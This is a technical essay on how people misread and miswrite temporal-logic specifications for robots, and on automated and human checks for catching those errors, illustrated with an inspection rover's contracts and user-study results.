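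Participants saw the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. This is a reason to be cautious about explanations written by language models, which also replace symbols with English. The length and nesting of the formulas didn't significantly affect accuracy either, although none had more than 49 symbols.

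Restructuring the formulas may help readers more than reformatting them. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) replaced one long formula with a hierarchy of smaller ones and found that users could understand complex robot tasks more easily. That may not mean they would catch more mistakes, since Siu and colleagues' participants liked the text format but scored no better on it.

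### Making reviewers show their work

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge a specification better if they have to try it out first. The study used 55 adults and a simpler game, in which a blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

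| Group | Task before answering | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths | Draw three winning paths to answer "valid", or one losing path to answer "invalid" | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths with feedback | The same, but a monitor rejects any path that violates the specification | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. The extra work roughly doubled the time participants took and frustrated some of them, especially those who got no feedback. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths violated the specification they were supposed to illustrate.

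Drawing paths could even mislead people. A single losing path proves that a specification is invalid, but drawing three winning paths doesn't rule out a losing one that nobody drew. Participants who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to produce correct examples, and the examples seem to have reassured them.

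One participant had a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot couldn't get itself tagged, the participant then checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training reviewers to look for such cases, and testing whether lawyers or compliance officers, who look for loopholes professionally, are better at finding them than formal methods experts.

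The same method works on the rover's arrival guarantee. A reviewer who asks how a Navigation node could satisfy the one-way version without doing its job will soon think of a node that reports arrival wherever the rover is. Picturing a successful arrival will not reveal this problem.

### Writing is harder than reading

The research on how well people understand linear temporal logic began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic to an audience that knew something about it, and nobody pointed it out. Two of the listeners later helped write *Little Tricky Logic*, in which Greenman and colleagues found that people often read the strong "until" as the weak one.

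The team first had 90 students write questions and answer each other's, to find out what confuses people without relying on experts' guesses. They then gave the most revealing questions to three more groups, who had to write formulas for English sentences, explain formulas in English, and judge whether a trace satisfied a formula. The questions were about simple things, such as a panel with three coloured lights.

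| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Judge a trace | about 12% wrong | about 3% wrong | about 14% wrong |

The last row counts only the wrong answers that the team linked to a particular misconception, so the true error rates may be higher. The researchers all had some experience with the logic, and most worked in formal methods, but they still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong.

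Later groups had similar difficulty. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested students on a course about self-programming agents. These students got 21% to 25% of their formulas wrong. Engineering students new to temporal logic got 66% wrong after only reading a textbook and 63% wrong, on harder questions, after a lecture. Attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace temporal logic, along with some of their colleagues, got 34% wrong. The organisers gave attendees only 15 minutes, and many took longer, so haste may explain some of the errors.

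### The typical mistakes

The table below shows common misconceptions from the 2022 study, transferred from coloured lights to the rover.

| Misconception | Intended meaning | Formula | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" goes without saying | Whenever the reading is red, the rover is returning one step later | red → X returning | Covers only the first step of the run |
| "Eventually" picks out the first occasion | The rover inspects waypoint 4 in exactly one step | F(inspect_4 ∧ X G ¬inspect_4) | Allows any number of earlier inspections |
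| "And" means "and then" | The rover inspects waypoint 4 and then moves off | F(inspect_4 ∧ moving) | The rover inspects and moves in the same step |
| "Always" can be added for emphasis | The rover is always driving until it is at the door | (G driving) U at_door | Unless it starts at the door, the rover must drive forever |
| "Until" allows the event never to happen | The rover drives until it is at the door, if it ever gets there | driving U at_door | The rover must get there |
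| "Until" ends what came before it | The motor runs until the rover is at the door, then stops | motor_on U at_door | The motor may keep running |

People often made the first four mistakes when writing formulas, and they made the two about "until" mostly when reading them. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud misread the strong "until" as weak when they explained formulas in English.

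Even robotics researchers make the second mistake in the table. Greenman and colleagues found it in a published robotics paper, in talks, and in the answers of four researchers. To rule out earlier inspections, the formula has to be ¬inspect_4 U (inspect_4 ∧ X G ¬inspect_4). An engineer who read the rover's REQ2 ("only needs" to inspect each waypoint "at least once") as "exactly once" might well write the mistaken formula, and a rover that inspected waypoint 4 nine times would satisfy it.

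Participants also made the "and then" mistake with "if", writing "if x then y" when they wanted y to happen one step later. This mistake may be why the Agent's guarantee about inspections conflicts with Navigation's guarantee at the moment of arrival.

People have trouble with "until" partly because its meaning varies in English. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) contrast two sentences in *Eventually, Understanding*. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" lets the robot stay in the dock once the battery is full. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor stops on arrival. The operator U has only the more permissive meaning, so someone who wants the motor to stop must add that to the formula, as in motor_on U (¬motor_on ∧ at_destination).

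Replacing symbols with English keywords can cause new mistakes. Some students in the 2022 study used Electrum, a modelling language that wrote the "next" operator as `after`. In English "after" joins two clauses, so students put it between two conditions. Electrum treated the space before `after` as "and", which produced formulas that required a light to be both on and off in the same step. Electrum accepted these formulas because their syntax was valid. The team renamed the operator `next_state` for later students, and the maintainers of Alloy, the language Electrum is based on, agreed to stop treating such spaces as "and".

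### Why a missing "always" is hard to catch

Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake in writing formulas, and many reviewers miss the omission because they read the formula as if "always" were there. One question asked participants to explain the formula Red → X X X Red, which means that if the red light is on at the first step, it is on three steps later. Four of the 11 students who thought aloud took it to apply at every step, not just the first. Four researchers made the same mistake, out of only about 17 who would have seen the question, because each researcher received a random three of the five reading questions.

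Suppose an engineer omits the G and writes the arrival requirement for waypoint 4 as (c ∧ p) → a, which applies only to the first step. As before, c stands for the command to go there, p for the position estimate and a for Navigation's conclusion. The rover starts at the door, so p is false in the first step and the formula is vacuously true, whatever Navigation does later. A monitor would never report a violation, and a reviewer who read the formula as "whenever c and p, then a" would miss the error.

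This mistake persists in data from practice exercises. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that makes its wrong options from known misconceptions, for instance by deleting a G from the right formula. By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. Of the wrong answers, 29% involved assuming an "always" that the formula doesn't contain, and another 24% involved assuming the formula is stronger in some other way, such as taking F x to mean that x is false until it first becomes true. The tutor gives people more questions on their weak points, so these shares don't measure how common each mistake is in general.

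Both mistakes lead people to think a formula requires more than it does. They are especially dangerous before a proof, because the engineer then believes the model checker has proved a stronger formula than it has.

### Formulas for logs that end

Robot logs are finite, and this adds another way to misread a formula. Greenman and colleagues asked participants about a formula that, transferred to a rover that reports its position at every second step, would be

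G(report → X(¬report ∧ X report))

On an endless trace, this formula describes a rover that keeps reporting every second step once it has begun. On a finite trace with the strong "next", which requires a next step to exist, every report requires another one two steps later, so no log that contains a report can satisfy the formula. A monitor that applied it to the log of a finished mission would flag a fault in a rover that had worked correctly. Seven answers missed this. One participant explained the formula correctly step by step but concluded only that the trace must have at least three states.

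People who were new to temporal logic also tended to think that a chain of "next" operators covers all the steps in between. When asked for a formula to prevent a light from staying on for three steps in a row, several wrote G ¬(X X X red), which allows the light to be on only in the first three steps. If `red` stood for a rover being in a high-radiation area, the formula would keep the rover out of the area for the rest of the mission, when the person writing it wanted only to limit how long each stay lasted.

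### Judging examples instead of formulas

People judged traces more accurately than they wrote or explained formulas, which suggests asking them about traces. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool for this called PICK, described in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. PICK starts with several candidate formulas, which a language model can supply, and the user accepts or rejects example traces until at most one candidate is left. In their experiment on linear temporal logic, novices using PICK did as well as people trained in the logic.

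The participants had essentially no knowledge of the logic and saw only traces. They typically classified 8 traces when there were three candidate formulas and 13 when there were nine. This effort is manageable for one important requirement but adds up over a document with a hundred of them.

The candidates in this experiment were answers that people had given in the earlier studies of misconceptions, so the result is good evidence that novices can tell the right formula from human mistakes, but weaker evidence that they can tell it from the mistakes of language models. Matching trained people is also a modest standard, because trained people often made mistakes in those studies.

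### From the experiments to a real review

None of these experiments reproduces a review of the rover's contracts, in which an engineer compares a formula with a requirement. Capture the flag was harder in one respect, because participants had to work out every possible plan on a particular map as well as understand the formula. They were also new to the task and lost less than a dollar for a wrong answer, whereas a professional reviewer knows the robot and has far more to lose. For reasons like these, Siu and colleagues do not apply their results directly to real robots, so the 45% is not an estimate of how well a professional review would work.

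The game was also easier because its intent was simple and everyone knew it. By contrast, whoever wrote the arrival requirement may never have decided whether Navigation should report a position that nobody sent the rover to. A reviewer could then understand the formula perfectly and still not know whether it is right.

Explaining a formula in English is probably the task closest to a real review, and participants in the 2022 study got 15% to 24% of these answers wrong. They did not know beforehand what the formula was supposed to mean. A reviewer who has just read the requirement does know, which might help them notice a difference or might lead them to read the intended meaning into the formula.

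Older experiments with Z, a specification language based on set theory and first-order logic, point to the second possibility. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter and colleagues found that trained computer scientists reasoned less logically when a formula referred to real things, because they relied on what they knew about those things. The rover's `at(x, y)` is easy to misread in this way, because it looks like a fact about the rover but stands only for Navigation's conclusion.

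The tendency to approve is the result most likely to carry over, because it has appeared in several tasks. Vinter found it in Z, and Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about traces from *Little Tricky Logic* and found that people had more trouble recognising a violation than a match. In the published arrival guarantee, "if … then" stands next to a ⇔. A reader who expects the two to agree could easily miss the difference, though anyone looking for one will spot it quickly.

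Siu and colleagues therefore propose showing the reviewer several specifications and asking which one is valid, instead of asking whether a single one is. For the arrival requirement, these could be the versions with ⇒ and ⇔. The reviewer could not approve both, so they would have to find out how the two differ.

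## Checks that compare a formula with its intent

Reviewers miss many errors when they only read a formula, so they need checks that look for particular kinds of error. A formula, like the intent, picks out a set of behaviours. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, compare the two sets using a pair of terms. A formula is sound if it admits only intended behaviours, and complete if it admits all of them. A correct formula is both. (*Intent Formalization* uses the same two words the other way round, so figures from the two papers are easy to mix up.)

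Suppose the author of the arrival requirement wants Navigation to report the rover's position truthfully at all times, including during an inspection. The one-way guarantee, with ⇒, is then complete because it allows every truthful report, but unsound because it also allows false ones. The published guarantee, with ⇔, is neither complete nor sound, because during an inspection it forbids the truthful report the author wants and requires silence instead.

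People usually notice an incomplete formula when they investigate why a good robot failed the check, but an unsound formula lets a bad robot pass, so no one has a reason to investigate.

No program can decide by itself whether a formula is correct, because it has access to the formula but not to everything the author intends. The English sentence doesn't mention inspections, so only the author could say what should happen during one, and the author may not have thought about it. Writing the intent out in full for a computer would produce another formula, which might also be wrong. A program can still find formulas that are wrong on almost any reading, and pairs of formulas that can't both be right.

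### Checks that need no person

**Types and unused names.** The cheapest check takes the formulas and the list of declared variables, and returns type errors and names that no formula uses. VANDA already rejects contracts that break the grammar of the rover's contract language. A list of unused names would reveal more:

- Localisation declares an input called `sensors`, but its contract never uses it, so any single position will do.
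- The Agent's third guarantee, about returning to the door, begins "for all x′, y′ and i", but x′ and y′ never occur again. In the other two guarantees they tie i to the rover's position, through at(x′, y′) and wayP(x′, y′) = i. Here that condition is missing, which is why the guarantee, read literally, sends the rover to the door at all times.

The check misses any mistake that has the right type, such as `position` in place of `at`.

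**Vacuity.** A formula "if A then B" is vacuous when A can never be true. A solver (a program that searches for values that make formulas true) can check for this, and would have exposed the Agent's model-checking property about waypoint 0, whose condition contradicts itself. That property passed verification, as vacuous formulas always do. The check therefore has to be a separate step, although Luckcuck and colleagues expect the verification of each node to weed out trivially true implications.

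A stronger version of this check also needs the node or a model of it. An engineer deletes one part of the formula's condition and checks whether the node still satisfies the formula. For example, the Navigation node that copies each move command into its arrival report satisfies "if the command is to move to waypoint 4 and Localisation places the rover there, Navigation reports waypoint 4". It still satisfies the formula when the part about Localisation is deleted, so its reports don't depend on where the rover is.

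Neither version detects a condition that is logically possible but never occurs in practice, such as an estimated position that exactly equals the goal. To find such a condition, someone has to count how often it was true in the robot's logs.

**Consistency.** A consistency check takes a set of formulas and asks a solver whether they can all be true together. The answer is usually yes, because a situation in which nothing happens satisfies most requirements. The conflict between Navigation's guarantee and the Agent's second guarantee, about uninspected waypoints, occurs only on arrival, so the engineer has to add an arrival to the query. For waypoint 4, in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for such solvers, it looks like this:

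```
(declare-datatype Command ((move4) (inspect4) (other)))
(declare-const command Command)
(declare-const position4 Bool)
(declare-const at4 Bool)
(declare-const inspected4 Bool)

; Navigation's guarantee
(assert (= (and (= command move4) position4) at4))
; The Agent's second guarantee
(assert (=> (and at4 (not inspected4)) (= command inspect4)))
; The situation: arrival at waypoint 4, not yet inspected
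(assert (and (= command move4) position4 (not inspected4)))

(check-sat)
```

Between two true-or-false expressions, `=` means ⇔. The result is `unsat`, which means no values satisfy all three assertions. Without the third assertion, the result is `sat`.

The solver can't determine which formula is wrong, and perhaps neither is. The query becomes satisfiable if the Agent's command gets a separate variable for the next message.

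**Realizability.** A realizability check takes the formulas and a division of the variables into inputs, which the surroundings control, and outputs, which the system controls. It determines whether some system could satisfy the formulas whatever the inputs. If none could, the tool can show a run that ends where the system has no allowed move, so the engineer doesn't have to think of the situation.

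Even if someone restores the missing condition in the third guarantee, there are several situations in which no command satisfies the Agent's contract. One occurs when Navigation reports two uninspected waypoints at once, since the Agent can send only one command. Another occurs at the end of every abandoned mission, when the rover arrives at the door, which is waypoint 0, and the last radiation status is still red. Nobody has inspected waypoint 0, so the second guarantee requires a command to inspect it, while the third requires a command to move to it. Someone who reads the guarantees one at a time is unlikely to notice this conflict.

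The result depends on which variables are inputs and which are outputs. Navigation's guarantee and the Agent's second guarantee are realizable together if an engineer checks them as one system with the command as an output. A system that never issues a move command satisfies both, because the rover never arrives anywhere.

### Realizability in a NASA study

In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues describe using this check on requirements for an electric aircraft that takes off on rotors and cruises on wings. Over eight months of part-time work, they wrote 53 requirements directly in FRETish, starting from diagrams, and revised them as the results came in. The main task was to specify the change from wings to rotors before landing, when the aircraft must slow from 120 knots to 20, losing at most 10 knots per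 clock tick.

| Requirements checked | Result | What the team learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for changing mode | Realizable | The aircraft could switch from wings straight to rotors at 120 knots, because no rule made it stay in a mode |
| Rules for staying in a mode added; landing mode within 10 ticks | Unrealizable | The limit was one tick too short |
| The same within 11 ticks | Realizable | Slowing down takes 10 ticks and the last mode change one more |
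| Wind of up to 30 knots added | Realizable | The aircraft could cancel out the wind by flying backwards |
| Negative airspeed forbidden | Unrealizable, even with 16 ticks | The wind could keep the ground speed too high |
| Wind limited to 20 knots | Realizable within 13 ticks | The aircraft can reach landing mode in any permitted wind |

The tools reported "realizable" for requirements that contained two of the worst errors, and a busy engineer might have taken this to mean the requirements were right. The team found the errors by looking at example traces of a system that meets the requirements. The tools didn't originally produce these traces for realizable requirements, and the team had the feature added because of cases like these. The check is automatic, but people who knew the aircraft had to look at the traces to recognize that it was flying backwards.

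Unrealizable results were harder to interpret. The tool can reduce the requirements to a minimal set that still conflicts, but this set sometimes left out a requirement needed to understand the others, such as the one limiting the aircraft to its four modes. Users then had to work out the cause by experiment.

The team also found a mismatch that the realizability check hadn't revealed. They generated a monitor for the rule that the wind stays below a limit. After one gust, the monitor kept reporting a violation even when the wind had calmed, because the formula meant "the wind has always been below the limit so far", so they added a reset button.

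### Comparing independent translations

If two translators work separately from the same English, a solver can compare their formulas A and B by searching for a behaviour that satisfies

(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B)

Two translators' formulas for the same requirement are equivalent if no robot behavior satisfies one and violates the other. If such a behavior exists, at least one translator has departed from the intent, or the English has two meanings.

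The developers of FRET use this idea on their own tool. Giannakopoulou and colleagues describe one component that compares the forward-looking and backward-looking formulas for the same kind of sentence, and another that generates traces and checks each formula's value against the value the definition of FRETish prescribes. These checks can catch errors in the translation from FRETish to logic, but they can't detect that an engineer chose the wrong FRETish sentence.

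Comparing translations of the arrival requirement reveals the difference between ⇒ and ⇔ only if the translators read "if" differently. Fischbach and colleagues found practitioners almost evenly split between the two readings, so two people working independently would disagree about half the time. Two runs of the same language model are less independent and may well make the same mistake.

In an example from Dai and colleagues, a model wrote 30 specifications for the task of finding the largest index at which a number in a list is smaller than the one before it, or returning −1 if there is no such index. Only five were correct. Eight made the same error of allowing −1 as an answer for every list, so a vote would have chosen a wrong specification.

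Their remedy is to have the model formalise each task in two languages built for that task:

1. The model writes ten first attempts in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts the attempts into fragments, which become the vocabulary of two small languages. A solver chooses the cuts so that none of the attempts has the same structure in both.
3. The model writes ten specifications in each language.
4. The program accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

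Dai and colleagues tested this on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the right outputs and rejected the wrong outputs of buggy programs. The first two columns of figures below are averages over three model settings.

| Method | Accepted specifications that were correct, HumanEval+ | The same, LiveCodeBench | Tasks with an accepted specification, HumanEval+ | The same, LiveCodeBench |
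|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every valid specification | 32% | 19% | – | – |
| Translate into English and back | 49% | 28% | 65% | 52% |
| Majority vote | 52% | 43% | 73% | 49% |
| Two languages | 60% | 57% | 30% | 9% |

Agreement between the two languages is better evidence than a vote, but about four in ten accepted specifications still failed or ran out of solver time on at least one test. The method also accepts no specification for most tasks. This is partly a strength, because the first attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The other methods accepted specifications for much larger shares of the tasks than these.

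Using two specification languages instead of one reduced shared errors only modestly. On HumanEval+, two wrong specifications were wrong in the same way 25% of the time when written in the same language and 22% of the time when written in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10% to 6%. All the tasks were short functions that didn't involve time, so these percentages don't apply to robots.

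Disagreement between specifications can be more useful than agreement because it can reveal a gap in the task description. One task asks whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but doesn't specify what to do if the second word is empty. Of 22 valid specifications written directly in logic, 13 required "true" in that case and a group of only 2 required "false". In one of the special languages, 8 out of 10 required "false", and in the other all 10 required "true". Neither answer is wrong, and only the task's author can decide which to require.

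### Checks that put a question to a person

One way to check a formula is to test it on behaviours that a person has listed as clearly right. A program checks that the formula allows them, then changes their outputs and counts how many of the altered versions the formula rejects. *Intent Formalization* surveys measures of this kind, which engineers can use before any code exists.

Three situations clearly satisfy the arrival requirement: the rover arrives and reports it, the rover is still on its way and sends no report, and the rover is elsewhere with no move command and sends no report. Both versions of the guarantee allow all three. Reversing the report in each gives a missed arrival, a premature report and a false report. The two-way version (⇔) rejects all three, while the one-way version rejects only the missed arrival. This doesn't prove that the two-way version is right, because the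 examples leave out a rover that is at the point without a move command. Nobody has yet decided what Navigation should do in that case.

The same kind of test, using altered outputs, found a very similar error in a specification that experts had rated "strong". GPT-4 had written it for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, but it didn't require every shared element to be in the result, so an empty result always passed. The "if" should have been "if and only if". Across the whole evaluation, automated measures found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent.

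When people come up with examples, they tend to think of successes. TiCoder, an interactive system that *Intent Formalization* also describes, generates inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" means the user doesn't want duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%.

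**Back-translation.** Someone turns the formula back into English, and the reviewer compares the result with the requirement. For the published guarantee, a perfectly plausible back-translation is:

> When the Agent has told the robot to move to a point and Localisation places it there, Navigation reports that it is there.

This is true of the formula, but it would be just as true if the formula had ⇒. It also sounds so much like the original requirement that a reviewer would probably approve it at once. A back-translation that exposes the difference has to include what the formula forbids:

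> Navigation reports a point if the current command is to move there and Localisation places the robot there. Otherwise, including while the robot is inspecting that point, Navigation must not report it.

Whoever writes the back-translation should not see the requirement, or they may paraphrase it instead of the formula. The explanations in Newcomb and Ochoa's study carry this risk, because the same model wrote both the formula and an explanation that matched phrases of the requirement to parts of the formula. Such an explanation helps a reader follow the formula, but it isn't independent evidence that the formula matches the requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa also suggest ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a timeline from the formula alone.

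In the automatic form of back-translation in the table above, a model turns the formula into English and back into logic, and a solver compares the two formulas. This tests whether the English describes the formula accurately, so a wrong formula with an accurate description passes. That may be why the method did no better than a vote.

**Simulation.** A simulator such as FRET's gives the right result for any trace, but the user has to come up with the trace. Someone who simulates a normal arrival will get the same result from ⇒ and ⇔.

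**Distinguishing traces.** PICK asks the author to accept or reject traces. The most useful trace for such a tool is one on which two candidate formulas disagree, because either answer eliminates at least one candidate. The query used for independent translations finds such a trace.

With ⇒ and ⇔ as the candidates, the solver can return a premature report, a false report, or a true report without a move command. It matters which. If it returns the false report, any sensible author will reject the behaviour. That eliminates ⇒ and leaves ⇔, although the author may not want ⇔ either. The engineer should therefore restrict the query to a rover that is at the point but has no command to move there. The question for the author becomes:

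> The robot is standing on waypoint 4 and inspecting it. Should Navigation report that it is at waypoint 4?

There are three possible answers, and each points to a different formula:

| Answer | Formula |
|---|---|
| It must | at(p) ⇔ position(p), because ⇔ with the command forbids the report and ⇒ doesn't require it |
| It must not | The published ⇔ |
| Either is acceptable | ⇒, together with at(p) ⇒ position(p) if Navigation must never make a false report |

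The engineer has to show two traces, one with the report and one without, to get all three answers from a tool that only takes "accept" or "reject". This also catches some careless answers, since rejecting both traces is contradictory.

A language model may produce dozens of candidates, and comparing them in pairs could take almost as many questions. ARTEMIS, a system presented in *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026), looks for traces that satisfy about half the remaining candidates and violate the rest. In the paper's example, three questions are enough to choose among nine candidates. Halving isn't always possible. If no trace satisfies more than one candidate, rejecting a trace eliminates only one candidate.

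ARTEMIS also simplifies the questions. A model splits the requirement into phrases and proposes FRETish fragments for each, such as "upon limit" and "whenever limit" for "exceeding sensor limits". The user first confirms that the phrases cover the whole requirement, which can catch a dropped condition. The traces then show only the variables that matter for one phrase. On five sets of real requirements, Mendoza and colleagues report 1.57 times the accuracy of earlier methods. For requirements with more than ten candidates, validation took 2.5 times less effort on average, and up to 10.8 times less.

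Like ClarifySTL, the method can't raise the question of ⇔ if all the candidates contain ⇒. The author can also misjudge a trace.

Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes a commercial version of this idea. The coding tool translates requirements into logic in the background, uses a solver to find contradictions, gaps and ambiguities, and presents each one as a question with two options. This is too few for the question about waypoint 4, which needs three. The user can also let a language model choose the answer. This avoids delay, but the model has no more information about the intent than the solver does.

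### A review procedure

The author's time is usually the scarcest resource, so the checks that take little effort should come first, and the author should see only what those checks leave unsettled. The first three steps need repeating after any change to a formula, because a repair can cause a new conflict.

1. **List type errors and unused names.** This takes seconds. Find out why each unused name is there before deleting it, because it may mark the place of a missing condition.
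2. **Test every "if" for vacuity.** Ask a solver whether the condition can be true. If a model of the node exists, delete each part of the condition in turn and see whether the formula still holds.
3. **Check consistency, then realizability.** For consistency, add the situations that the mission has to pass through. For the rover, these include arrival, inspection, a red reading and the return to the door. Look at an example trace even if the result is "realizable".
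4. **Get a second translation.** Give another person or a different model only the English and the list of symbols, and ask for a different notation, such as FRETish instead of temporal logic. Have a solver compare the results, and keep any trace on which they disagree.
5. **Run the examples.** Collect behaviours with undisputed answers, reverse their outputs, and examine every altered version that the formula still admits.
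6. **Read a blind back-translation.** It has to state what the formula forbids as well as what it requires. Someone other than its writer should compare it with the requirement.
7. **Ask the author about the disagreements.** Show a concrete situation and offer "must", "must not" and "either". Write each answer into the English requirement and add it to the examples, so that the next reviewer doesn't have to ask again.
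8. **Count conditions in the logs.** Once the robot or its simulator runs, record how often the condition of each formula came true. If the count for the arrival guarantee is zero after 47 drives, the absence of missed arrivals means nothing.
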